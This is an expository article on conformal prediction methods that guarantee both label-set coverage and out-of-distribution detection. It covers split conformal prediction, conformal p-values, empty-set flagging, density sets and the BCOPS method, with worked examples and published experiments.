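# Conformal methods that guarantee both prediction coverage and out-of-distribution detection

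## What a coverage guarantee and a detection guarantee each promise

An image classifier trained on ten kinds of animal has one output for each kind and none for anything else. If it receives a photograph of an octopus, which is not among the ten, it still computes ten probabilities that add up to one. A program that reports the most probable kind will therefore name one of the ten, such as a frog. The size of that probability is not much help in detecting the error, since it could still be 0.95.

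Two changes would make such a system more useful. Instead of a single label, it could return a set of labels large enough that it very probably contains the right one. It could also flag strange inputs by declaring them out-of-distribution (OOD) and returning no label for them. An OOD input, such as the octopus, comes from a different distribution than the system's own data, while an in-distribution input comes from the same one. The system accepts any input it does not flag.

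Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods that can give both prediction sets and out-of-distribution flags a known error rate. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing it in the 1990s. The methods use held-out data to calibrate the raw outputs of an existing model, whether the model is good or bad. They assume nothing about how the model works, but they do assume that the held-out data and new data are exchangeable, meaning that their order doesn't affect their joint distribution. The octopus violates this assumption.

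### Split conformal prediction

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) describes split conformal prediction, the most widely used version, for this kind of classifier. The user picks an error rate $\alpha$, say 0.1, and proceeds as follows.

1. Train the classifier and freeze it. Keep $n$ labelled examples out of training; these form the calibration set.
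2. Choose a nonconformity score $s(x,y)$, a number that is large when label $y$ fits input $x$ badly. A simple choice is one minus the probability that the classifier gives to $y$.
3. Compute the score of every calibration example with its true label. Sort the $n$ scores and take the $k$-th smallest, where $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ and the brackets mean rounding up. Call it $\hat q$.
4. For a new input, try each of the ten labels in turn and keep those whose score is at most $\hat q$. The labels that remain are the prediction set.

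With 19 calibration pictures and $\alpha = 0.1$, $k = \lceil 20 \times 0.9 \rceil = 18$, so the threshold is the 18th smallest score, which is 0.80 in this example. For a new picture, the classifier assigns probabilities of 0.52 to cat, 0.31 to dog, 0.09 to deer and 0.08 to the other seven classes combined. The scores are 0.48 for cat, 0.69 for dog, 0.91 for deer and higher for the rest. Only cat and dog have scores below the threshold, so the prediction set contains those two classes.

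Coverage is the probability that the set contains the true label, and here it is at least 90%. The proof needs the data to be exchangeable, which means that reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from one distribution have this property. Pair the new picture with its true label, which nobody knows yet, and call the resulting score $s_{\text{new}}$. The set contains the true label exactly when $s_{\text{new}} \le \hat q$. Training ended before the calibration data came into play, so the $n$ calibration scores and $s_{\text{new}}$ are exchangeable too. Leaving ties aside, $s_{\text{new}}$ is then equally likely to be the smallest of the $n+1$ scores, the second smallest, and so on up to the largest. Each place has probability $1/(n+1)$, and therefore

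$$P(s_{\text{new}} \le \hat q) = \frac{k}{n+1} = \frac{\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil}{n+1} \ge 1-\alpha.$$

In the example this is 18/20. Rounding up adds less than $1/(n+1)$, so without ties the coverage cannot exceed its target by more than that.

The argument doesn't depend on how good the classifier is, though that does affect the size of the sets. If the scores were random noise, as Angelopoulos and Bates point out, each set would be a random sample of the labels, just large enough to reach the target coverage. Too little calibration data also affects the sets. With 19 pictures and $\alpha = 0.01$, $\hat q$ should be the 20th smallest of 19 scores. There is no such score, so $\hat q$ is infinite and every set contains all ten labels.

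### The conformal p-value

The same ranks can drive a detector. Replace the score of an input and a label by a score $t(x)$ of the input alone, again with high values for strange inputs. One minus the classifier's largest probability would do, or the distance from $x$ to the nearest training image. The conformal p-value of a new input $x$ is

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : t(x_i) \ge t(x)\}}{n+1},$$

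where $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are the calibration inputs and $\#$ counts how many of them score at least as high as $x$. An input stranger than all of them gets $1/(n+1)$, the smallest possible value. The rule is to flag $x$ when $p(x) \le \alpha$. (Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, let low scores mark the outliers, which reverses the inequality inside the count and alters nothing else.)

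If the new input is in-distribution, its score is equally likely to have any of the $n+1$ ranks, so without ties $p(x)$ is equally likely to be $1/(n+1)$, $2/(n+1)$ and so on up to 1. The chance that it is at most $\alpha$ is $\lfloor \alpha(n+1) \rfloor/(n+1)$, rounding down this time, which never exceeds $\alpha$. Ties can only raise the p-value, so this chance still doesn't exceed $\alpha$. With 19 calibration pictures and $\alpha = 0.1$, the detector flags an input when at most one calibration picture scores at least as high. Without ties, it flags an in-distribution input with probability 2/20. This calculation uses no labels.

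Prediction sets can also be defined with p-values. Each candidate label $y$ gets a p-value from the rank of $s(x,y)$ among the calibration scores, and the prediction set contains the labels with a p-value above $\alpha$. Vovk (2012) defines the set this way in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*. In *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026) state the hypothesis being tested, which is that the calibration data and the pair $(x,y)$ are jointly exchangeable. A label stays in the set when a permutation test on these data does not reject that hypothesis.

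A prediction set comes from ten tests on one picture, and a flag comes from a single test. In both cases, the guarantee limits how often a test rejects a true hypothesis, which means leaving the right label out of the set or flagging a familiar picture. The rank argument gives no lower bound on a test's power, which is how often it rejects a false hypothesis. Low power makes prediction sets large, which the user can see, but it makes a detector miss unfamiliar pictures, such as an octopus that it accepts as a frog.

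### Four rates

Once a system both flags inputs and returns sets, four different probabilities are in circulation, and people easily take one for another.

| Quantity | Probability that… | Data needed to estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage over all in-distribution inputs | the set for an in-distribution input contains its true label | labelled in-distribution data |
| Coverage among accepted inputs | the same, given that the detector accepted the input | labelled in-distribution data |
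| False flag rate | the detector flags an in-distribution input | in-distribution data, labels unnecessary |
| Detection rate | the detector flags an OOD input | examples of that kind of OOD input |

In a made-up example, a system receives 1,000 in-distribution pictures and 200 pictures of octopuses, which are out of distribution. The detector flags 50 of the in-distribution pictures, a false flag rate of 5%, and 60 of the octopuses, a detection rate of 30%. Of the 950 in-distribution pictures it accepts, 855 get a prediction set that contains the right label, so coverage among accepted in-distribution inputs is 90%. Coverage over all in-distribution inputs is 85.5%, because a flagged picture gets no label and counts as a miss. Of all 1,090 sets the system returns, 78% contain the right label, because 140 of the sets are for octopuses and none of those contains it.

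Coverage also depends on whether calibration comes before or after detection. Suppose the user sets $\hat q$ on all the calibration data, so that prediction sets cover 90% of in-distribution inputs, and then adds a detector that withholds some of the sets. The 90% guarantee no longer applies to the sets that remain. If the detector flags 200 of 1,000 in-distribution inputs, and all 200 had sets containing the true value, then only 700 of the remaining 800 sets contain it, or 87.5%. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) warns that coverage among selected cases can be far below the nominal rate when the selection depends on the model's own output. In practice, one would expect removing unusual inputs to raise coverage, since they tend to be hard, but this is not guaranteed. Calibrating only on inputs the detector accepts fixes the problem.

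In-distribution data are enough to estimate the first three rates, but they contain no information about the fourth, the detection rate, because it depends on what the OOD inputs are like. A detector that ignores the picture and flags 5% of all inputs at random has the required false flag rate of 5%, but detects only 5% of OOD inputs. A real score should do much better on many kinds of OOD input, and a user with a folder of octopus photographs can measure its detection rate on octopuses. That measurement doesn't show how well the score detects bicycles, and no useful detection rate can hold for all OOD inputs without some assumption about them. Lowering $\alpha$ tightens the guarantee on false flags but makes every input harder to flag, including the octopuses. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) describes OOD detection as a hypothesis test in which controlling false rejections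 often leads to low power, meaning a low detection rate.

### When the true label is not on the list

The table gives no coverage for OOD inputs. For the octopus, coverage is undefined because the proof ranks the score of the new input paired with its true label, and the classifier has no output for "octopus" from which to compute that score. We could count every such case as a miss, but coverage on octopuses would then be zero for every method and threshold, since prediction sets contain only labels from the list, so it would be useless as a target. A system can usefully flag an octopus, or return an empty set and treat that as the flag.

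An input can also be OOD while its true label is on the list, as when a cat is photographed by a thermal camera. Coverage is still meaningful then, but it isn't guaranteed, because the new score no longer comes from the same distribution as the calibration scores. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) evaluates five models that predict chronic kidney disease, with conformal sets aimed at 90% coverage. On test patients from the public data set behind the models, four of the five reached between 91.8% and 98.4%. On a cohort from MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital records, all five fell to between 20.6% and 24.7%. The true label was always on the list, since the only labels are disease and no disease, and picking one at random would have covered about half the patients.

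### Guarantees on average and guarantees for one calibration set

The probability in the rank proof is taken over the draws of both the calibration set and the new input. But a hospital or a company draws its calibration set once and then uses the resulting threshold for years. Its long-run coverage is fixed by that draw and could be below $1-\alpha$, because the theorem guarantees only that the average coverage over all possible calibration sets is at least $1-\alpha$. As Bates and colleagues put it, the method works on average across researchers with different data sets, which may not satisfy any one of them.

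When the data are independent draws and the scores have no ties, the distribution of long-run coverage across users is known exactly. Let $F(s)$ be the probability that a fresh in-distribution example scores at most $s$, so that a user's long-run coverage is $F(\hat q)$. Applying $F$ to the $n$ calibration scores gives $n$ independent uniform draws between 0 and 1. $F(\hat q)$ is the $k$-th smallest of these, so it follows a Beta distribution with parameters $k$ and $n+1-k$, whatever the model or the data distribution. With 19 calibration pictures and a 90% target, long-run coverage averages 90%, but about one user in twelve gets less than 80%. With 1,000 calibration points it typically lies between 88% and 92%, which is why Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about that many. In *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers*, Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu (2026) mention the same effect as a practical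 drawback of split conformal prediction, since a user who specified 90% may observe something closer to 85% with a small calibration set.

In the kidney study, one of the five models, a logistic regression, covered only 80.3% of patients even on the familiar data set. The study links the shortfall to the model's badly calibrated probabilities, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because the rank proof holds for any score, however bad. An unlucky calibration set, a small test set, or a split that was not exchangeable could produce the same figure.

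False flag rates vary in the same way. Bates and colleagues plot the distribution of these rates for several sizes of calibration set. With 100 points and a target of 10%, the true false flag rate exceeds 15% for about one user in eighteen. With 1,600 points, a rate above 12% is very unlikely. Small targets are harder to hit because the spread relative to the target is roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{n\alpha}$. With a 1% target and 1,600 points, there is still a real chance of a rate above 1.5%.

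A user who finds this too loose can have a stronger guarantee, under which the error rate for the calibration set in hand is at most $\alpha$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of that set. The recipe is to run the same method at a stricter level $\alpha'$. Vovk's simple formula for it is

$$\alpha' = \alpha - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With $n = 1000$ and $\alpha = \delta = 0.1$, this gives $\alpha' \approx 0.066$. The formula is crude, and solving for $\alpha'$ from the Beta distribution gives about 0.088 for the same guarantee. The average guarantee uses the 901st smallest calibration score as its threshold, the exact high-probability version uses the 913th, and Vovk's formula uses the 935th. Each increase in the threshold makes the prediction sets somewhat larger.

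Bates and colleagues build a version for detectors that holds for all flagging thresholds at once, so the user can choose a threshold after seeing the p-values. This version raises every small p-value a little. With 1,000 calibration points and $\delta = 0.1$, a p-value of 0.025 becomes about 0.038, so the detector misses some octopuses it would otherwise have flagged.

Exchangeability is enough to guarantee coverage on average, but guaranteeing it with high probability requires the stronger assumption that the data are independent draws from one distribution. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that the quantiles of the calibration scores must approach the true quantiles as $n$ grows, which exchangeability does not ensure.

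### Subgroups and single inputs

Neither version guarantees coverage within any particular group of inputs. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population with 90% of people in group A and 10% in group B. Prediction sets that always contain the right label for group A and never for group B have 90% coverage overall. Vovk makes the same point with an error rate of 10% for men and 0% for women, where giving 5% as "the" probability of error would be unsatisfactory. *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) gives an example from drug discovery, where the sets can meet their coverage target over the whole library of compounds but understate the uncertainty for the most promising ones.

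A method that promises 90% coverage for each single input, whatever the distribution, must produce prediction sets too large to be useful. Suppose no single input has positive probability. Take any input $x$ and any label $y$, and add to the data distribution a tiny probability $\epsilon$ of drawing exactly that pair. Now $y$ is the right label at $x$, so the method must include it there with probability at least $1-\alpha$. But the added pair appears among $n$ examples with probability at most $n\epsilon$, which can be made as small as we like, so the data almost always look the same as before. The method must therefore include $y$ at $x$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$ under the original distribution too. This is true of every label, so with ten labels and $\alpha = 0.1$, the average set contains at least nine of them.

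False flags fall on the in-distribution inputs with the highest scores instead of being spread evenly. Once the calibration set is fixed, $p(x)$ is a fixed number for each picture, so the detector either always flags that picture or never does. If a tenth of the ordinary pictures were taken at night and these score highest, a detector with a 10% false flag rate can flag nearly all of them and no other ordinary pictures.

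Calibrating separately within each group solves the problem for groups that the user names in advance, because the rank proof then applies to each group. Gibbs and colleagues extend this to overlapping groups. Each group still needs enough calibration data of its own. At $\alpha = 0.1$, every prediction set for a group with eight calibration examples contains all ten labels, and the group's detector never flags anything.

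## Using an empty prediction set as the flag

The simplest way to get both guarantees is to flag an input as out-of-distribution when its prediction set is empty, which requires no separate detector. The method calibrates one acceptance region per class and returns every label whose region contains the input. If no region contains the input, the set is empty, which means that the input fits none of the known classes.

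### One acceptance region per class

Let $s(x,y)$ again measure how badly input $x$ fits label $y$. The user groups the calibration examples by their true label instead of pooling their scores. For a class $y$ with $n_y$ examples, the threshold $\hat q_y$ is the $k_y$-th smallest of their scores, where $k_y = \lceil (n_y+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$. The prediction set is $C(x) = \{y : s(x,y) \le \hat q_y\}$, and the system flags $x$ when $C(x)$ is empty.

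The rank proof applies within each class, as it does within any group, so coverage is at least $1-\alpha$ for every class and therefore for all in-distribution inputs together. The guarantee on flags takes one more line. An empty set contains no label at all, so it always misses the true one, and therefore

$$P(C(X) = \varnothing) \le P(Y \notin C(X)) \le \alpha.$$

Coverage among accepted inputs is at least as high as overall coverage, because a set that contains the true label is never empty:

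$$P(Y \in C(X) \mid C(X) \ne \varnothing) = \frac{P(Y \in C(X))}{P(C(X) \ne \varnothing)} \ge 1-\alpha.$$

A separate detector added after calibration gives no such guarantee.

With one pooled threshold, these bounds still hold on average, but coverage can be much lower for a rare class. *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening* (2026) reports this problem in computer searches for drug candidates, where separate thresholds restored the rare class's coverage.

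### An example with three classes

Suppose the classes are cat, dog and deer, with 99 calibration pictures each, and $\alpha = 0.05$. A picture's score for a class is its distance to the nearest training picture of that class, measured on features from a neural network. For each class, $k_y = \lceil 100 \times 0.95 \rceil = 95$, so the threshold is the 95th smallest of the 99 calibration scores. Suppose the thresholds are 2.1 for cat, 2.6 for dog and 1.8 for deer.

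| New picture | Distance to cats (limit 2.1) | Distance to dogs (limit 2.6) | Distance to deer (limit 1.8) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1.2 | 3.0 | 4.1 | {cat} |
| Small, fluffy dog | 1.9 | 2.4 | 3.8 | {cat, dog} |
| Octopus | 5.2 | 4.7 | 5.5 | empty, so flagged |
| Fox | 3.3 | 2.5 | 2.9 | {dog} |

The fox is also OOD, but it is close enough to the dogs that the method accepts it, and the proof does not rule this out.

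Of 1,000 new pictures of cats, about 950 get a set that contains "cat". The other 50 get either an empty set or a set with only wrong labels. If 30 sets are empty and 20 contain only "dog", the false flag rate for cats is 3%, and coverage among accepted cats is 950/970, or 97.9%.

A single rare class can prevent the detector from flagging any input. At $\alpha = 0.05$, a class with 18 or fewer calibration examples has an infinite threshold, so its label appears in every prediction set and no set is empty.

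Each label's p-value now comes from its own class, and the set is empty when the largest of these is at most $\alpha$. *A tutorial on conformal prediction* (2007) defines a prediction's credibility as the largest $\alpha$ that leaves the set empty, and *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) notes that this equals the largest p-value. If the octopus is farther from each class than all 99 of that class's calibration pictures, its credibility is 1/100. Credibility can depend heavily on the score. In the tutorial, an iris flower with an unusual sepal length has a credibility of 32% with a nearest-neighbour score and 8% with a score based on the average of each species. At $\alpha = 0.1$, only the second score flags the flower.

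### Class densities instead of label probabilities

The example used distances, not the classifier's own probabilities. Hechtlinger, Póczos and Wasserman (2018), in *Cautious Deep Learning*, explain why this matters with Bayes' rule:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid y)\,p(y)}{p(x)}.$$

Most classifiers estimate the left side, the probability of a label given the input. Dividing by $p(x)$ removes the information about how rare inputs like $x$ are. For an outlier, $p(x \mid y)$ is tiny for every class, but if it is much larger for one class than for the others, that class still gets a probability near one.

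Their method therefore sets its thresholds on $p(x \mid y)$, the density of class $y$ at $x$. For each class, the user fits a density estimate to some of the examples and evaluates it on the rest. The threshold is the density that a fraction $1-\alpha$ of these held-out examples meet or exceed. This rule omits the "+1" in the rank, so coverage can fall short of the target, but by less than $1/(n_y+1)$. The estimate need not be accurate, since the prediction sets depend only on how it ranks inputs. Each class has its own estimate, so the user can add or remove a class without retraining the others.

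Hechtlinger and colleagues tried this on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They used an existing network to turn each photograph into 2,048 numbers, then fitted a density to these numbers for each class. At 50% coverage, the sets contained 2.7 labels on average, and 25.2% of the sets were empty. These sets are large for such low coverage. In *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction* (2020), Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues averaged only 1.76 labels at 90% coverage by thresholding the label probabilities of a network with similar accuracy.

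Density sets are large partly because each class's density is estimated without data from the other classes. *Prediction and outlier detection in classification problems* (Guan and Tibshirani, 2019) constructs two classes that differ clearly in one measurement and not at all in nine others. Density sets contain both labels for many of these inputs, even though the first measurement alone would separate the classes. The paper's method, BCOPS, uses density ratios learned partly from unlabelled test data.

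The density method flagged all 100 images of random noise at $\alpha = 0.01$, but noise is easy to detect. The ordinary classifier that Hechtlinger and colleagues used for comparison gave its top label for the noise, "Kite", an average probability of only 0.08, so a threshold on that probability would probably have worked too. Eleven paintings by Jackson Pollock were a harder test. The density method gave all of them empty sets at $\alpha = 0.5$, while the ordinary classifier gave seven of them a label such as "Coil" or "Ant" with probability above 0.5. At that setting, however, the density method also flags a quarter of ordinary photographs.

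ImageNet has no class for boxing matches, but a photograph of one got an empty set only when $\alpha$ was 0.55 or more. The photograph therefore looked more typical of at least one class than about half of that class's own photographs did. The paper counts this as a success, but at any practical $\alpha$ the system would have accepted the photograph.

### What a single $\alpha$ costs

Hechtlinger and colleagues also classified portraits of celebrities as men or women. The proportion of empty sets was roughly $\alpha$ at every level, so almost every error was a false flag. This is typical of an accurate classifier. A set misses the true label if it is empty or contains only wrong labels. When the classifier rarely confuses the classes, the second kind of miss is rare, so most of the errors that make up the chosen rate are empty sets.

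When the score is one minus the label's probability and all classes share a threshold $\hat q$, the number of false flags has an exact lower limit. The prediction set contains every label whose probability is at least $1-\hat q$, so a non-empty set always contains the most probable label.

Suppose the top class is right for 97% of in-distribution inputs and coverage is exactly 90%. Whenever the top class is right and the set is not empty, the set contains the true label. This can happen for at most 90% of inputs, since that is the coverage. For the remaining 7% or more, the top class is right but the set is empty:

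$$P(C(X) = \varnothing) \ge 0.97 - 0.90 = 0.07.$$

When all classes share one threshold, the false flag rate is at least the classifier's accuracy minus the coverage. A more accurate classifier therefore causes more false flags at the same $\alpha$, and the extra flags withhold answers that would have been right. *Conformal Bayesian Computation* (2021) reports an example on breast cancer data. At 80% target coverage, almost 19% of the sets were empty, none contained both labels, and the single labels were rarely wrong. The lower bound may not hold when each class has its own threshold, because the most probable class can miss its threshold while a less probable class meets a lower one.

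These empty sets also flag the wrong inputs. When a method selects labels by their probability, the set is empty if the largest probability falls below the threshold. This happens most easily when the classifier divides the probability evenly between classes. If the threshold is 0.6, a picture with probabilities of 0.55 for cat and 0.45 for dog gets an empty set, although {cat, dog} would be a sensible answer.

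Lowering $\alpha$ to 0.03 would remove the 7% minimum but make OOD inputs harder to flag. *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* (Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman, 2016) illustrates this with three overlapping classes in a plane. The region with empty prediction sets shrinks as $\alpha$ falls from 0.2 to 0.1, and at 0.05 it is gone, so the system accepts every input. Someone who wants 90% coverage and a 1% false flag rate needs separate thresholds for coverage and flagging, which methods such as Learn then Test provide.

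### High probabilities far from the training data

A score based on label probabilities can also fail on inputs that are nothing like the training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for networks built from ReLUs, units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise.

1. A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into finitely many convex regions. Within each region, the output $f_k$ for class $k$, before conversion to a probability, is a linear function of the input plus a constant.
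2. Multiply an input $x$ by a growing number $c$. Since there are finitely many regions and all are convex, $cx$ eventually enters one region and stays there. From then on, $f_k(cx) = c\,\langle v_k, x\rangle + a_k$, where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are fixed.
3. Let $m$ be the class with the largest $\langle v_k, x\rangle$. Barring ties, its lead over every other class grows in proportion to $c$, so its probability tends to 1:

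$$p(m \mid cx) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{l \ne m} e^{\,c\langle v_l - v_m,\, x\rangle + a_l - a_m}} \to 1.$$

The nonconformity score of label $m$, one minus this probability, therefore tends to zero. Once the score is below all the calibration scores, the label has a conformal p-value of 1, so the prediction set contains the label at every $\alpha$ below 1. Calibration can't correct this because it uses only the rank of the score. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) attributes the problem to training, where there are no data outside the training region to create further boundaries, so the outermost regions extend indefinitely.

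The theorem doesn't apply directly to images, since pixel values can't grow without limit. Even so, Hein and colleagues found high probabilities on unfamiliar images. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The network's top probability averaged 0.95 on test images from CIFAR-10 and 0.80 on photographs of house numbers. A threshold that flags 5% of the CIFAR-10 images detects only 22% of the house numbers. Training the network to give even probabilities on noise raised this detection rate to 88%. On CIFAR-100, which contains photographs of other kinds of object, the detection rate stayed at about 29%. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proposes an extra class whose probability provably dominates the others far from the data.

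*Catching Disguised Transients with ASTRANet* (Sasli, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests this score with a classifier that sorts the spectra of short-lived events in the sky into seven classes. The test included 289 spectra from 11 other classes left out of training. At $\alpha = 0.10$, 77.5% of these spectra got exactly one label, which was necessarily wrong. One came from a blazar, a galaxy with a jet pointing towards Earth, and the classifier gave it a 92.7% probability of being a cataclysmic variable, a kind of double star. At $\alpha = 0.20$, 40% of the 289 spectra got an empty set. But the classifier is right on 86.6% of spectra from the seven classes, so at 80% coverage at least 6.6% of those must get an empty set too.

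### Methods that never return an empty set

Many conformal methods remove empty sets on purpose. Sadinle and colleagues looked for the smallest average set size at a given coverage, and empty sets help to lower that average. They considered empty sets undesirable, however, and proposed either inserting the label an ordinary classifier would choose or lowering the thresholds until no input has an empty set. *Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction* (2024) inserts the top label, which can't break the coverage guarantee because it only enlarges the set. Either remedy leaves the system with no empty sets to use as a flag. Wasserman, a co-author of the Sadinle paper, later treated empty sets as useful in *Cautious Deep Learning*.

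Adaptive prediction sets, another common method, add labels from the most to the least probable until their total probability reaches a calibrated threshold $\tau$. The version that Angelopoulos and Bates describe always includes the top class, so it never flags an input either. A randomised version, which Angelopoulos and colleagues used on ImageNet, can return an empty set. It draws a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 and includes the top class only if $u$ times that class's probability is at most $\tau$. The set can be empty only if the top probability exceeds $\tau$, so this version flags a random selection of the inputs with the highest top probabilities, regardless of whether they are unusual.

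*Abstention Spends Its Budget on Local Label Variance More Than on Novelty* (2026) reports that 2.6% of randomised adaptive sets were empty on a random split of a collection of molecules. Adding the top class to these empty sets raised coverage from 90.6% to 93.0%, so the top class was right for about nine in ten of the molecules that an empty-set rule would have flagged.

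## BCOPS: prediction sets trained against unlabelled test data

Density sets don't account for how the classes compare with one another, and label probabilities don't reflect how rare an input is. In a 2019 preprint, published in a statistics journal in 2022, Guan and Tibshirani proposed a score that avoids both problems. Their method, BCOPS (balanced and conformal optimised prediction sets), uses the unlabelled inputs awaiting prediction, which many systems already collect. If a tenth of these inputs are octopuses, they form a cluster that is missing from the training data, and a classifier can learn where that cluster lies without any labelled octopuses.

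Like density sets, BCOPS gives each class its own acceptance region and flags inputs whose prediction sets are empty, so its false flag rate is at most $\alpha$ on average.

### The weight that minimises wrong labels

Let $f_k(x)$ be the density of class $k$ in the training data, for $K$ known classes. Guan and Tibshirani assume that the test data have density

$$f_{\text{test}}(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \tilde\pi_k f_k(x) + \varepsilon\, e(x),$$

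where $\tilde\pi_k$ is the share of class $k$ among the test inputs, $\varepsilon$ is the share of OOD inputs and $e(x)$ is their density. The shares can differ from those in training, and $e$ can be any density. However, each $f_k$ must stay the same, so the cats in the test data must resemble the cats in the training data. A batch with many thermal photographs of cats breaks this assumption. BCOPS would probably flag them, because the classifier would find such pictures only among the test data.

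The prediction sets should contain as few labels as possible while covering each class:

$$\min_C \int |C(x)|\,\mu(x)\,dx \quad \text{subject to} \quad P_k(k \in C(X)) \ge 1-\alpha \ \text{ for every } k.$$

Here $|C(x)|$ is the number of labels in the set, $P_k$ is the probability for inputs of class $k$, and the weight $\mu(x)$ sets how heavily each label at $x$ is penalised. The problem can be solved separately for each class by finding the region with the smallest total weight that contains a fraction $1-\alpha$ of the class. This is equivalent to finding the most powerful test of $f_k$ against $\mu$. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the solution is to accept $x$ when $f_k(x)/\mu(x)$ is above a threshold, set so that a fraction $\alpha$ of class $k$ falls below it.

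A constant $\mu$ gives density sets. If $\mu$ is the density of all the training data, the result is the "in-sample ratio", which is proportional to the label probability $p(k \mid x)$. BCOPS uses $\mu = f_{\text{test}}$, and Guan and Tibshirani prove that this minimises the expected number of wrong labels per test input. At $x$, the label $k$ is wrong with density $f_{\text{test}}(x) - \tilde\pi_k f_k(x)$, and dividing $f_k(x)$ by this quantity ranks inputs the same way as dividing it by $f_{\text{test}}(x)$. Every label is wrong for an octopus, so minimising wrong labels favours empty sets for octopuses.

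The fox that got the label "dog" in the previous section shows how BCOPS differs from density sets. Suppose 30% of the test inputs are dogs and 10% are foxes. Where the foxes cluster, let the dog density be 1 and the fox density 10, so that $f_{\text{test}} = 0.3 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 10 = 1.3$ and the ratio $f_{\text{dog}}/f_{\text{test}}$ is 0.77. On the far side of the dog cluster, the dog density is also 1 but there are no foxes, so $f_{\text{test}}$ is 0.3 and the ratio is 3.3. Density sets treat the two places the same because the dog density is equal in both. BCOPS drops the label "dog" near the foxes first because the ratio is lower there, so most of the dogs it misses look like foxes.

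The same ratio can also wrongly flag a cat or dog as an outlier. Where the two classes overlap, $f_{\text{test}}$ is high compared with the density of either class alone, so the prediction set for an ambiguous picture could exclude both labels. A small $\alpha$ limits this, because each region can leave out only a small part of its class.

### The algorithm and its coverage

In practice nobody knows these densities, and estimating them is difficult when inputs have many measurements. BCOPS avoids this by using

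$$v_k(x) = \frac{f_k(x)}{f_k(x) + f_{\text{test}}(x)},$$

which ranks inputs in the same order as $f_k/f_{\text{test}}$. This is the probability that $x$ came from class $k$ rather than from the test data, given equal numbers of each, so an ordinary two-class classifier can estimate it. High values now mean a good fit, the reverse of a nonconformity score.

1. Split the labelled data at random into halves A and B, and do the same with the unlabelled test inputs.
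2. For each class $k$, train a classifier on the A halves to separate the labelled examples of class $k$ from the test inputs. Train another on the B halves.
3. Take a test input $x$ from half A. Use the classifier from half B to score both $x$ and the $n_k$ labelled examples of class $k$ in half A.
4. Compute the p-value of $x$ for class $k$, which is the share of these $n_k+1$ scores that are no higher than the score of $x$. Keep the label $k$ if the p-value is at least $\alpha$, rounded down to a multiple of $1/(n_k+1)$.
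5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for the test inputs in half B, with the two halves exchanged.

With 99 cats in half A and $\alpha = 0.05$, a picture keeps the label "cat" if at least four of those cats score no higher than it does.

If the picture is a cat, the rank proof applies, because the classifier from half B was trained without this picture or the 99 cats. Without ties, coverage is 96%. The test data influenced the score only through half B. Changes in the class proportions don't affect coverage, since the proof compares cats only with cats.

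The proof holds even for a classifier whose scores are random noise, but the prediction set for any input would then include each label with probability 96%. With three classes and independent noise, only about one octopus picture in 16,000 would get an empty prediction set.

Guan and Tibshirani also prove that the average size of the sets approaches the smallest possible as the data grow. This result requires the classifiers to converge to the true ratios, and the ratios to be neither too steep nor too flat near the thresholds. With many measurements per input, convergence usually requires a parametric model that is approximately right, which is a much stronger condition than coverage needs.

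### Simulated data, digits and network attacks

Guan and Tibshirani first compared the three weights on simulated data with ten measurements per input. The two known classes differ only in the first measurement, which centres on 0 for the first class and 3 for the second. The OOD inputs match the first class except in the second measurement, which centres on 3 instead of 0. They used 1,000 training examples and 1,500 test inputs, and a third of the test inputs were OOD. BCOPS and the in-sample ratio used random forests, which combine many decision trees. The target coverage was 95%.

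| Method | Detection rate | Known inputs given exactly the right label | Coverage of the two classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density sets | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.96 and 0.97 |
| In-sample ratio | 0.20 | 0.94 | 0.94 and 0.95 |
| BCOPS | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.96 and 0.97 |

The second measurement doesn't help separate the two known classes, so a forest trained only on them gains nothing from using it. Density sets do use it, but they weight it equally with eight measurements that are pure noise. BCOPS trains a classifier to distinguish each class from the test data, where the second measurement separates a third of the inputs from the rest.

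The next test used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with 0 to 5 as the known classes and 6 to 9 appearing only in the test data. BCOPS gave the fewest labels to the unseen digits, and density sets gave the most. On the known digits, though, BCOPS was slightly less accurate than the in-sample ratio with the same type of classifier.

Han, Xu and Guan (2023), in *Conformalized Semi-supervised Random Forest for Classification and Abnormality Detection*, ran a similar test with 500 images per digit and a 95% coverage target. They counted an error whenever a test image's prediction set contained a wrong label, so for an unseen digit any label was an error. The error rate was 23.7% for BCOPS, 33.8% for sets based on a random forest's label probabilities, and 89.0% for density sets.

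Guan and Tibshirani's third experiment used network connection records from a 1999 intrusion detection contest. The known classes were normal traffic and two types of attack. Other types of attack, unseen in training, made up about 3.5% of the test data. An ordinary random forest correctly classified 99.999% of connections from the known classes but labelled more than half of the unseen attacks as normal. BCOPS flagged 97.3% of the unseen attacks while covering 99.940% of the normal connections and 99.942% of the known attacks.

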